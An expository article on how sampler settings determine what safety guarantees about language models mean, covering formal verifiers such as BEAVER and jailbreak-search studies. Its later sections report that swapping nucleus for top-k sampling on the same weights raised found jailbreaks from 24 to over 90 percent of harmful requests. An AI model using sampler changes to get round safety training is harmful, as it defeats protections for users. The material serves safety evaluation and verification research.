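# Decoding and sampling settings in guarantees about language models

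## How a language model's probabilities become text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. A separate procedure, the sampler, uses these probabilities to pick one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result, until the response is complete. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. The sampler has its own settings, and whoever runs it can change them quickly without changing the weights.

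A guarantee about a model, such as that it will never give instructions for making a nerve agent, has to account for both the weights and the sampler. Safety tests evaluate text, which the weights and sampler produce together, so a model can pass under one sampler and fail under another. How much the results can differ depends on what each sampler does with the probabilities.

### From text to probabilities

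A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A typical vocabulary contains tens of thousands to a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). One special token marks the end of a response.

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and they need not add up to anything. Only the differences between them matter: adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

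$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that divides every logit before any other step. At $T = 1$ the logits are unchanged, so the result is the next-token distribution that the model's weights define.

In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the tokens' probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, and at temperature 2 they are 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. The distribution becomes flatter as the temperature rises. The same numbers can be calculated without the logits by raising each temperature-1 probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

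The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in view:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The prompt is $x$, and the last token $y_m$ is the end marker. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. With hundreds of tokens, the product is tiny even for an ordinary response.

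An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step. Every response of finite length therefore has a positive probability, whatever the prompt, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, and this includes the responses a developer most wants to rule out.

### The samplers

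Aboulalaâ splits the choice of a token into two stages. The sampler may first reshape the next-token distribution, and then it draws a token at random from the result. The draw is equivalent to picking a uniformly random point on a line of length 1, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. Samplers differ mostly in how they reshape the distribution.

Plain sampling, also called ancestral or pure sampling, draws each token from the next-token distribution at temperature 1, without reshaping the distribution or removing any tokens. It produces each response with exactly the probability that the product formula gives, which makes it the natural baseline for comparing other samplers. Its weakness is the long tail of poor tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that the tail holds 3 percent of the probability at each step and that a response runs to 500 tokens. The chance that the response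 contains no tail tokens is then $0.97^{500}$, about one in four million.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, without any randomness. It is the limit of temperature sampling as $T$ goes to 0. Software often offers it as "temperature 0" and picks the largest logit, since the logits can't be divided by zero. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, the best continuation of X has probability 0.5, and the best continuation of Y has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with X and produces a response of probability 0.30, even though the best response starting with Y has probability 0.36.

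Beam search would find that one, because it keeps several partial responses at once. With a beam width of $k$, it extends each of its $k$ partial responses by every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by their probability so far, keeps the best $k$ and repeats. It then returns the best finished response. Many versions adjust the score for length, because a longer response's probability is a product of more numbers below 1, so it would otherwise tend to rank lower. The method dates back to a 1976 speech recognition system. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of sampling methods, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) credit its use in neural sequence models to Graves (2012) and Sutskever and colleagues (2014).

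*A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) found two versions of beam search in common use. The first sets finished responses aside and stops as soon as it has collected $k$ of them. The second leaves finished responses in the beam, where better unfinished ones can still replace them, and stops when all $k$ places hold finished responses. With the same weights and beam width, the two versions scored 34.4 and 33.1 on a standard measure of summary quality on one news dataset. Greedy decoding scored 34.3, so only the first version beat it. According to Aboulalaâ, chat systems had largely dropped beam search by 2026 because it tends to give bland and repetitive text. It does better in translation, where the input largely determines the output.

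Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws the next token from them. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), a paper on generating short fiction, introduced the method and used $k = 10$. It argues that fully random sampling can let in very unlikely words, which are mistakes that don't occur in the model's training. However, a fixed $k$ keeps the same number of tokens regardless of how many are sensible. After "The capital of France is" there is one sensible token, and $k = 10$ admits nine others. At the opening of a story, where hundreds of tokens might be suitable, $k = 10$ excludes most of them.

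*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which lets the number of candidate tokens vary. It adds up token probabilities, starting with the most probable token, until the total reaches a threshold $p$. It then drops the remaining tokens, rescales the probabilities of those it kept, and draws one. The kept set, called the nucleus, may hold a single token when the probability is concentrated and a thousand when it is spread out. The formula in that paper stops when the total is at least $p$, while Welleck and colleagues (2020) require the total to be strictly greater than $p$.

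Top-k and nucleus (top-p) sampling are both forms of truncation. Software can truncate by setting a dropped token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero, something no temperature above 0 can do. In practice people combine these settings, and Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, then rescaling. The order matters because a high temperature flattens the distribution before the nucleus step, so the same $p$ can let in more tokens.

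Best-of-n draws $n$ whole responses independently for the same prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used an early version that sampled $n$ summaries at temperature 0.7 and kept the top-scoring one, with $n$ as high as 512. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied best-of-n to 4, 16 or 64 answers from a question-answering system that could browse the web.

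Best-of-n always contains another sampler, which generates the $n$ responses. Welleck and colleagues point out in their survey that this inner sampler can be freely swapped for another. A description of the largest WebGPT system would have to give the temperature of 0.8, the 64 draws and the reward model that ranked them, because "best-of-64" specifies only the number of draws. The same survey lists fourteen methods that work token by token, some of which use a second language model to adjust the probabilities of the first.

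### A four-token example

Take a prompt that a model ought to refuse, and suppose that the first token of the response has only four candidates. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.90 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.019 for C and 0.001 for D. The first three each open a refusal, in different words. D opens the forbidden answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the first token settles the matter: after D the forbidden answer always follows, and after A, B or C it never does. (A real vocabulary would add many thousands of other tokens, most with tiny probabilities.)

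The table gives the probability of each first token under five samplers, after rescaling.

| Sampler | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.901 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9995 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

Plain sampling produces the forbidden answer, D, once in a thousand responses on average. Greedy decoding always produces A. Top-k sampling with $k = 3$ removes D and redistributes its probability of 0.001 among the other three answers, whose probabilities barely change.

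Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches the threshold $p$. A alone has probability 0.90 and A and B together have 0.98, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps two tokens. With $p = 0.9995$, the first three tokens total only 0.999, so D is kept as well. The sampler then drops nothing and behaves exactly like plain sampling. For this prompt, "top-p 0.9995" in a configuration file therefore gives no protection against rare tokens, though a reader might assume it does.

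At $p = 0.999$, whether D can be sampled depends on which definition the sampler uses. The probabilities of A, B and C add up to exactly 0.999, which completes the nucleus and excludes D if the total must be at least $p$, but D stays if the total must be greater than $p$. Real probabilities seldom land exactly on a threshold, but this case shows that a small difference in the definition can determine whether a sampler ever gives the forbidden answer.

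The output of beam search is harder to predict from the table because beam search ranks whole responses. With a width of 3 or less, it permanently discards D after the first step. With a width of 4, it keeps D for at least one more step, and what happens after that depends on the later tokens. A's 0.90 may be spread over many wordings of the refusal, each with a small probability. If the forbidden answer has one dominant wording, that wording could in principle be more probable than any single refusal, and a wide enough beam could find it.

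The other settings change how likely an option is to appear without ruling any out. A temperature above 1 raises D's probability above one in a thousand, and repeated sampling gives it more chances to appear.

### What the weights fix and what they leave open

Holtzman and colleagues showed that the same weights can produce very different text depending on the decoding method. They prompted GPT-2 Large, a version of the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, and with a width of 64 or more it ended the response immediately, without producing any text. Plain sampling produced an incoherent story about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

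A property proved about a model under plain sampling can fail under another decoding method. In a 2020 paper, Welleck and colleagues studied one such property, that every response eventually ends. Under plain sampling this holds with probability 1 for a large class of models, because the end marker has at least some fixed minimum probability at every step, so the chance of never picking it is zero. They then constructed a model in that class that always ranks the end marker last. Any sampler that drops at least the lowest-ranked token at each step can never pick the marker, so the response never ends. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling can all fail in this way. They also found runaway responses in experiments with trained models. One of their remedies was to change the sampler so that it always keeps the end marker among the candidates.

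Truncation usefully removed D in the four-token example, but here it removes the one token that the guarantee relied on. Best-of-n also leaves the underlying model unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human judgements, stresses this and calls it a sampling technique. But the responses that reach users can differ a good deal from single draws, because a reward model has picked them.

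Ji and colleagues write that decoding, their word for what the sampler does, "sits between a language model and everything we do with it". The weights determine the distribution at temperature 1, and the sampler determines the text users see. A guarantee about that distribution therefore applies to the text only once someone specifies the sampler.

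## What a guarantee has to specify

A guarantee about a language model has to specify five things: the sampler, the prompts, the number of responses, the property those responses must have, and the strength of the claim. If any of these is missing, people can read the same sentence as different promises. For example, "This model does not give instructions for making a nerve agent" could mean that the model will never give them with any sampler, or that it refused once in a test.

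### Property, prompts, sampler and number of responses

A property needs a judge, meaning a person or program that decides whether a response violates it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give three examples: a list of banned words, a trained classifier and human moderators. The guarantee covers only what its judge counts as a failure, and judges differ. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, compared several judges for a tool that searches for jailbreaks, which are responses that break a model's safety rules. On Meta's Llama 2 (7B), the tool found jailbreaks for 35 percent of prompts when the judge was a word filter and for 70 percent when it was a small language model. The judge also guides the search, so better searching may explain part of the difference.

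A guarantee can cover a single prompt, a fixed list of prompts, or a large population of prompts that someone samples from. Each prompt has its own distribution over responses, so a proof about one prompt does not apply to a rewording of it.

The sampler includes every setting that affects the text. The length limit is easy to forget. If generation stops after 32 tokens, no response can fail at token 33, but a user with a higher limit might see a failure there.

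The number of responses matters because a promise about one answer to one user is much weaker than a promise about a million conversations.

### Four strengths of claim

With the other parts fixed, a guarantee can still make claims of very different strength:

1. No failure is possible. The failure probability is exactly zero, so the sampler's support contains no failures.
2. The likeliest response is not a failure.
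3. Each response fails with probability at most ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.0001.
4. No failure occurs in n responses.

A claim that none of $n$ responses will fail holds only with some probability, unless failure is impossible. If each response fails independently with probability $q$, that probability is $(1-q)^n$.

The table applies these claims to the four-token prompt, where token D begins the forbidden answer and has probability 0.001 under plain sampling. It assumes that each first token leads to one fixed response.

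| Sampler | No failure possible | Likeliest response is not a failure | Failure probability at most 0.0001 | Chance of no failure in 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | false | true | false | 0.905 |
| Greedy decoding | true | true | true | 1 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | true | true | true | 1 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | true | true | true | 1 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9995 | false | true | false | 0.905 |

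If ε were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, all five samplers would satisfy the bound on the failure probability. So whether this model "passes" under plain sampling depends on the choice of ε.

The claim about the most likely response is true in every row, but only because the example assumes one fixed response per token. Suppose instead that the model spreads each kind of refusal evenly over 2,000 wordings, while the forbidden answer still has only one. The most likely refusal then has a probability of 0.90/2,000, or 0.00045. This makes the forbidden answer, at 0.001, the most likely single response under plain sampling, although the failure probability hasn't changed. Greedy decoding would still start with A and refuse, so a guarantee about the most likely response is different from a guarantee about the greedy response.

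If failure is impossible, the other three claims follow. If each response has at most an ε chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n responses is at most n times ε, even if the responses aren't independent. A guarantee that the most likely response is harmless implies none of the other claims.

### How formal verification fixes the sampler

Formal verification means proving that a system has a property, instead of testing it on examples. The proof starts from a mathematical description of the system, which for generated text has to include the sampler.

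A guarantee's sampler can be hard to spot. Nazeri and colleagues seek the probability of a harmful response given a model, a prompt, a maximum length and a judge. They specify the sampler only in their definition of generation, which uses plain sampling. Changing the temperature therefore changes the probability they want to bound. In their illustration, with the same model and prompt, they observed no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1. Their method proves a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, so it can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

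Truncation can also be part of the description. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that treats every partial text as a state and every next token as a move to another state. To keep the number of states manageable, it follows only the most probable tokens, stopping when their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches k. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that stands for everything the tool did not explore. Standard model-checking software then computes the exact probability that the process reaches, for example, a biased text.

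On the four-token prompt with α = 0.95 and k = 3, LLMCHECKER would keep A and B, send a probability of 0.02 to the terminal state and report a failure probability of zero. This is correct for a sampler that truncates in the same way, since rescaling never restores a dropped token. It is wrong for plain sampling, which can still choose D from the unexplored part. The unexplored part also grows with length: if the tool keeps 90 percent of the probability at each of ten steps, about 65 percent of the total can end up in terminal states.

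In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), the same three researchers remove the sampler's randomness. They use a language model to make decisions in small simulated worlds, such as driving a taxi on a grid without running out of fuel. Their tool queries the model for an action in every situation the taxi can reach, then computes the exact probability that the taxi runs out of fuel. This requires the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so they fix the random seed, the number that determines the sampler's random draws. The proof applies to the decisions made with that seed. With another seed, the model might choose different actions, and the probability would have to be recalculated.

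### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name that computes upper and lower bounds on the failure probability for one prompt at a time. These bounds hold with certainty given the model's probabilities, whereas statistical bounds from sampled responses hold only at some level of confidence. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the authors have since revised it heavily.

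BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses, known as a token trie. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. Each node has a probability, which is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The leaves are the nodes that have no branches yet. A leaf is complete if it ends with the end marker and incomplete if the response could go on. The verifier repeats the following steps:

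1. Take the most probable leaf that is still unresolved.
2. If the leaf is incomplete, run the network on it once and add a branch for each possible next token.
3. If the leaf is complete, ask the judge whether it is a failure.

It stops when every unresolved leaf has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of network runs. Let $F$ be the total probability of the leaves that the judge has found to be failures, and $S$ the total for those it has found acceptable. The failure probability $q$ then satisfies

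$$F \le q \le 1 - S$$

These bounds hold at every step. When BEAVER expands a leaf, the probabilities of the new branches add up to that of the old leaf, so no probability is lost. The unresolved probability, $1 - F - S$, belongs to responses that may or may not have the desired property. Suresh and colleagues state the bounds for the opposite event, that a response has the property. They also prove that expanding the most probable leaf first reaches a given tolerance in the fewest possible network runs.

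BEAVER can't keep every branch when the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. In the main experiments, it keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each expansion, within the top 99 percent of the probability. This resembles truncation, but BEAVER counts the dropped probability as unresolved instead of rescaling what remains, so the bounds stay valid for plain sampling.

### Two expansions by hand

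Suresh and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy model that writes computer commands. A user asks it to show all files, including hidden ones. A response fails if it contains `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes permissions, or `/etc/passwd`, a sensitive system file. At the start, the response could still pass or fail, so $q$ lies between 0 and 1.

The first expansion gives the root six branches: `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15, `rm` with 0.12, `chmod` and `cat` with 0.05 each, and the end marker with 0.03. Any response that starts with `rm` or `chmod` is a failure whatever comes next, so the judge can rule on these two branches early, and $F$ = 0.17. The end marker produces an empty response, which is harmless, so $S$ = 0.03. Now $q$ lies between 0.17 and 0.97.

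The most probable unresolved leaf is `ls`. After it, the model gives `-la` a probability of 0.6, the end marker 0.3 and `-R` 0.1. Multiplying these by the 0.60 for `ls` gives 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. The complete response `ls` is harmless, so its 0.18 raises $S$ to 0.21, and $q$ now lies between 0.17 and 0.79.

The paper classifies a prompt as risky if BEAVER proves that the failure probability is above 0.1, as safe if BEAVER proves that it is at most 0.1, and otherwise as open. This prompt is classified as risky after a single expansion because the judge rules on `rm` and `chmod` early. When BEAVER consults the judge only on complete responses, with a tolerance of 0.08, it uses eight network runs and proves only that the failure probability is between 0.09 and 0.42, which leaves the prompt open.

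### What BEAVER found

The revised paper tests five open-weight models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains an email address from a known list of Enron addresses. In the secure code task, the model continues a C or C++ file, and a pattern detector looks for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and a response fails if a classifier gives any opening part of it a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Each prompt includes instructions that push the model to comply. Responses have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

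| Model | Privacy: risky prompts of 300 | Secure code: risky prompts of 300 | Toxicity: risky prompts of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 103 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 117 | 281 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 120 | 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 155 | 279 |

The verdict on each prompt is proved, but the share of risky prompts in the population has to be estimated from the sample of 300. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, 103 of the 300 prompts were risky, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 40 percent for that share.

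Suresh and colleagues compare BEAVER with a sampling-based verifier, which draws whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The sampling verifier's bounds are as certain as BEAVER's, but it spends computation on repeated responses. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky, though the advantage depends heavily on the task. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 93 toxicity prompts as risky and the sampling verifier 4, but on secure code the counts were 97 and 95. The toxicity ratio is about 23, so the 7.6 figure presumably pools several models. On privacy, the two verifiers reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many network runs on average.

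With the same budget per prompt as BEAVER, the method of Nazeri and colleagues certified 20 of 50 toxicity prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 47.

Proving that a prompt is safe is harder than proving that it is risky. Harmless text usually comes in many wordings, each with a small probability, so BEAVER has to add up many of them to reach 90 percent. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of prompts proved safe from 24 to 93, but the number proved risky only from 100 to 108. The lower tolerance also took 28 times as many network runs and left 99 prompts undecided.

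The same method can measure properties unrelated to safety. In the first version of the paper, BEAVER showed that Qwen3-4B's average probability of solving a problem from a symbolic maths set is between 34.3 and 35.6 percent. With the same budget, the sampling verifier narrowed this only to between 34.1 and 43.3 percent.

### Does BEAVER certify the weights themselves?

In the revised paper's introduction, Suresh and colleagues describe their result as a certificate about "the weights themselves". The main experiments all use plain sampling at temperature 1, without truncation. An appendix repeats them for Qwen3-4B under other samplers, this time rescaling the probabilities after truncation as a deployed system would.

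| Sampler | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 106 / 101 / 93 | 50 / 159 / 91 |
| T = 0.75 | 102 / 100 / 98 | 45 / 170 / 85 |
| T = 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| T = 0.7, p = 0.8, k = 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Greedy decoding | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

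Most of the change is from open to safe, because sharper sampling concentrates the probability on fewer responses and leaves less unresolved. But some verdicts reverse from risky to safe. Greedy decoding leaves no prompt open, so of the prompts that are risky under plain sampling, at least 18 of the 103 secure code prompts and at least 21 of the 52 toxicity prompts must be safe under greedy decoding. Random variation is too small to explain this. The software that runs the model computes slightly different probabilities each time, but two runs with identical settings disagreed on only 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

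The number of risky prompts can also stay stable while the risk changes a lot. A prompt counted as risky under plain sampling fails more than 10 percent of the time, while one counted as risky under greedy decoding fails every time. The table includes no sampler with a temperature above 1, so the results are not evidence about flatter distributions.

Temperature 1 is the natural baseline, but the weights determine the distribution at temperature 0.5 just as completely, and certificates for the two temperatures can contradict each other. In the toy model, temperature 0.5 squares and rescales each next-token probability, so the combined probability of `rm` and `chmod` as the first token falls from 0.17 to 0.042. The harmless complete responses (`ls -la`, `ls`, `echo ~`, `echo` and the empty response) have a total probability of more than 0.905 at this temperature. The failure probability is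 therefore between 0.042 and 0.095, so the prompt is safe, although it was provably risky at temperature 1 with the same weights.

Elsewhere in the paper, Suresh and colleagues note that temperature, top-k and top-p change the bounds, and they advise anyone who deploys a fixed configuration to verify that configuration directly. They also call BEAVER orthogonal to the decoding strategy. This fairly describes the method, which works for any fixed sampler that picks one token at a time, but each certificate it produces applies to only one sampler. "The weights under plain sampling" would be more accurate than "the weights themselves". Bounds that cover a range of samplers require a different argument.

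### The decoding strategy as an input

Lin and colleagues make the sampler an explicit part of the question. Their "jailbreak oracle problem" takes a model $M$, a decoding strategy $D$ (their term for the sampler), a prompt $p$, a judge $J$ and a probability threshold $\tau$. It asks whether there is a response $r$ such that

$$\Pr_D[r \mid M, p] \ge \tau(|r|) \quad \text{and} \quad J(p, r) = 1$$

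where $|r|$ is the length of the response in tokens and $J(p, r) = 1$ means that the judge calls it a jailbreak. The threshold depends on length because long responses all have tiny probabilities. Lin and colleagues set it to a fixed fraction, usually one ten-thousandth, of the probability of a typical response of the same length under the same sampler.

This extends the claim about the most likely response to every response above a certain probability, but it still does not bound the failure probability. In the four-token example with one fixed response per token, the average probability of a sampled response is $0.90^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.019^2 + 0.001^2$, or about 0.82, so the threshold, one ten-thousandth of that, is about 0.00008. The forbidden answer has a probability of 0.001, which is above the threshold, so the answer to the problem is yes. If the model spread that 0.001 evenly over 1,000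 wordings, each would have a probability of 0.000001 and the answer would be no, but users would still see a failure once in a thousand responses. For the same reason, the one ten-thousandth does not mean "one jailbreak in 10,000 generations", as Lin and colleagues suggest, because it is relative to the probability of a typical response, which may itself be very low.

One search for jailbreaks covered 128 harmful requests, with up to ten minutes per request. With each model's default sampler, the share of requests for which the search found a jailbreak ranged from 7 percent for Llama 2 (7B) to 95 percent for Vicuna v1.5 (7B). Llama 2 defaults to temperature 0.6 and p = 0.9, and Vicuna to temperature 0.9 and p = 0.6, so the figures compare combinations of weights and sampler settings.

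Lin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8B) with different sampling settings and the same weights. They found jailbreaks for 24 percent of the requests with the default nucleus sampling (temperature 0.6, p = 0.9), and for more than 90 percent with top-k sampling, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Their explanation is that when a refusal is very likely, nucleus sampling may keep only tokens that lead to one, while top-k always keeps k tokens, however improbable some of them are. The threshold may also contribute, because a sampler that spreads probability more widely makes typical responses less probable, which lowers the threshold a jailbreak has to meet.

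For 30 of the 128 requests, the searches found no jailbreak under the default sampler but found one under every alternative tested. The paper takes this as support for an earlier hypothesis that safety training overfits to default sampler settings. The evidence for this hypothesis is weaker than the evidence that top-k makes jailbreaks easier to find, because 89 of the 128 searches under the default sampler ran out of time. Only 8 finished without finding a jailbreak, so the searches for at least 22 of the 30 requests timed out and might have found jailbreaks if they had run longer.

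## Guarantees that an output can never occur

The strongest of the four claims, that no failure is possible, is false for every softmax model under plain sampling, as long as at least one finite response would count as a failure. The softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, and the smallest probability it can give is easy to work out. Suppose the vocabulary has $N$ tokens and the gap between the highest and lowest logits is $g$. The sum in the softmax's denominator is at most $N$ times its largest term, so at temperature $T$ every token satisfies

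$$P_T(v) \ge \frac{e^{-g/T}}{N}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a gap of 30, this floor is about $10^{-18}$ at temperature 1. If the gap never exceeds 30, a response of $m$ tokens has a probability of at least the floor raised to the power $m$. Training can widen the gap, but the floor stays above zero as long as the logits are finite. Sparse alternatives to the softmax can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

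### Is a tiny probability as good as never?

An event with probability $10^{-300}$ will, in practice, never happen. If people drew $10^{30}$ responses, the chance of it occurring even once would be at most $10^{-270}$. If a developer could prove that the combined probability of all failures was this small, the guarantee would be as good as impossibility for that prompt and sampler.

But numbers like this are usually the probability of a single response. If every token in a 500-token response has probability 1/4, the response has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, and models produce responses like that all the time. The relevant number is the total probability of every wording of the forbidden answer.

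### What finite precision does to the argument

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they can round very small probabilities to exactly zero. In the common 32-bit format, the softmax gives zero to any token whose logit is more than about 103.28 below the highest, according to *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026). *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) gives the same threshold for PyTorch, and a threshold of 92.19 for a 16-bit format. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all the others before computing the exponentials, which keeps numbers from getting too large but doesn't prevent rounding to zero. In *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025), low-precision formats turned some of GPT-2's word probabilities into zeros, which made the average training loss infinite.

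These zeros make a poor guarantee. The sampler handles one token at a time and never computes the probability of the whole response, so rounding doesn't affect the response with probability $10^{-301}$. Rounding rules out an answer only if every wording of it contains a token that rounds to zero. The zeros also depend on the settings. A logit gap of 120 gives zero at temperature 1, but temperature 2 reduces the gap to 60, which gives a probability the 32-bit format can represent.

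The limited precision of random numbers can also make a token impossible to sample. Suppose a sampler draws its random point from $2^{24}$ evenly spaced values, or about 17 million. A token with probability $10^{-12}$ usually falls between two of these values, so the sampler can't pick it. If a value does land on the token, the sampler picks it about once in 17 million draws, which is far too often. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that 32-bit random noise noticeably distorted sampling in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, but found no notable problem in models that write token by token. *GRAFT* (2026) tested PyTorch's standard sampler with 400,000 draws from an artificial distribution, and the unlikely tokens came up 0.993 times as often as they should, with an error of 0.011. This suggests that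 the sampler handles ordinary rare tokens well, but it is no evidence about tokens with a probability of one in a billion, because 400,000 draws would almost certainly miss them.

### Truncation can make an output impossible

Truncation deliberately gives some tokens zero probability. *DiFR* (2025) describes the sampling algorithm that most language model software uses. The algorithm sets the logits of all dropped tokens to minus infinity, adds random noise multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest result. Adding finite noise to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, so a dropped token can't be picked at any temperature.

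This works only if truncation comes before temperature. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that llama.cpp truncates first by default, while the Transformers library applies the temperature first. In the four-token example, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ drops the forbidden token D at temperature 1. If the sampler first applies a temperature of 3, the probabilities of the other three tokens total only 0.943, so D stays in with a probability of 0.057.

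Truncation also removes tokens based on their probability, not their content. If a model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) notes. Rewording the prompt might make D the most probable token, which every truncation method keeps. Even for one prompt, the proof can be infeasible. Top-k sampling with $k = 3$ allows up to $3^{100}$ responses of 100 tokens, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, and the proof would have to show that none of them is a failure.

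The software also has to truncate correctly. InfoQ (2025) reported that a compiler bug had affected the top-k step for requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

### When a response is certain to end

Truncation can also remove a guarantee, such as the guarantee that every response ends, which Welleck and colleagues studied. They call a model consistent if the probability of an infinitely long response is zero under plain sampling. A sampler is consistent with respect to such a model if it keeps that probability at zero.

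Their proof that many models are consistent is about the hidden state, the list of numbers $h$ that the network computes from the text so far. The logit of each token is the product of $h$ with a fixed vector for that token, plus a constant. The argument has three steps:

1. If the size of $h$ stays below some bound however long the text gets, the logits stay within a fixed range.
2. The gap between the logits is then bounded, so the end marker has at least some fixed probability $\xi > 0$ at every step.
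3. The chance that a response is still going after $t$ tokens is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

The proof doesn't show that responses end soon. If the end marker's probability were one in a million at every step, the average response would be a million tokens long.

Giving the end marker a positive probability at every step also does not guarantee that a response will end. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the hidden state grows without limit. The end marker's probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. It never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that the probability of the response ever ending is only about 0.702.

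Most current language models are transformers, which don't have this problem. Du and colleagues prove that the hidden states of a transformer with a fixed number of layers stay within a bounded region, however long the text is. Every such model therefore ends its responses with probability 1 under plain sampling. The proof relies on the softmax giving every token a positive probability, so it does not cover sparse output layers.

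### A model that never stops

Welleck and colleagues constructed a small network to break this guarantee. It updates its hidden state after every token, and one part of that state always contains positive numbers no greater than 1. In the matching positions, the vectors for ordinary tokens are positive and the vector for the end marker is negative. The other part of the state records which tokens have already appeared, so it can't raise the end marker's logit before the marker appears. Ordinary tokens therefore always have positive logits and the end marker always has a negative one, so it ranks last at every step.

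Because the hidden state is bounded, plain sampling still ends with probability 1, but greedy decoding and top-k sampling never pick the end marker. Nucleus sampling excludes the marker whenever its probability is below $1 - p$. Beam search always drops it unless the beam is at least as wide as the vocabulary, because every other extension of the same partial response ranks higher. When a decoding method always excludes the marker, the response is infinite with probability 1.

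Welleck and colleagues then looked for the same problem in models trained on Wikipedia text. They gave two kinds of recurrent network the first ten tokens of a sentence and counted how many responses reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. The table shows the percentage that did, averaged over ten training runs.

| Sampler | Simple recurrent network | LSTM (a recurrent network with a longer memory) |
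|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35 | 1.53 |
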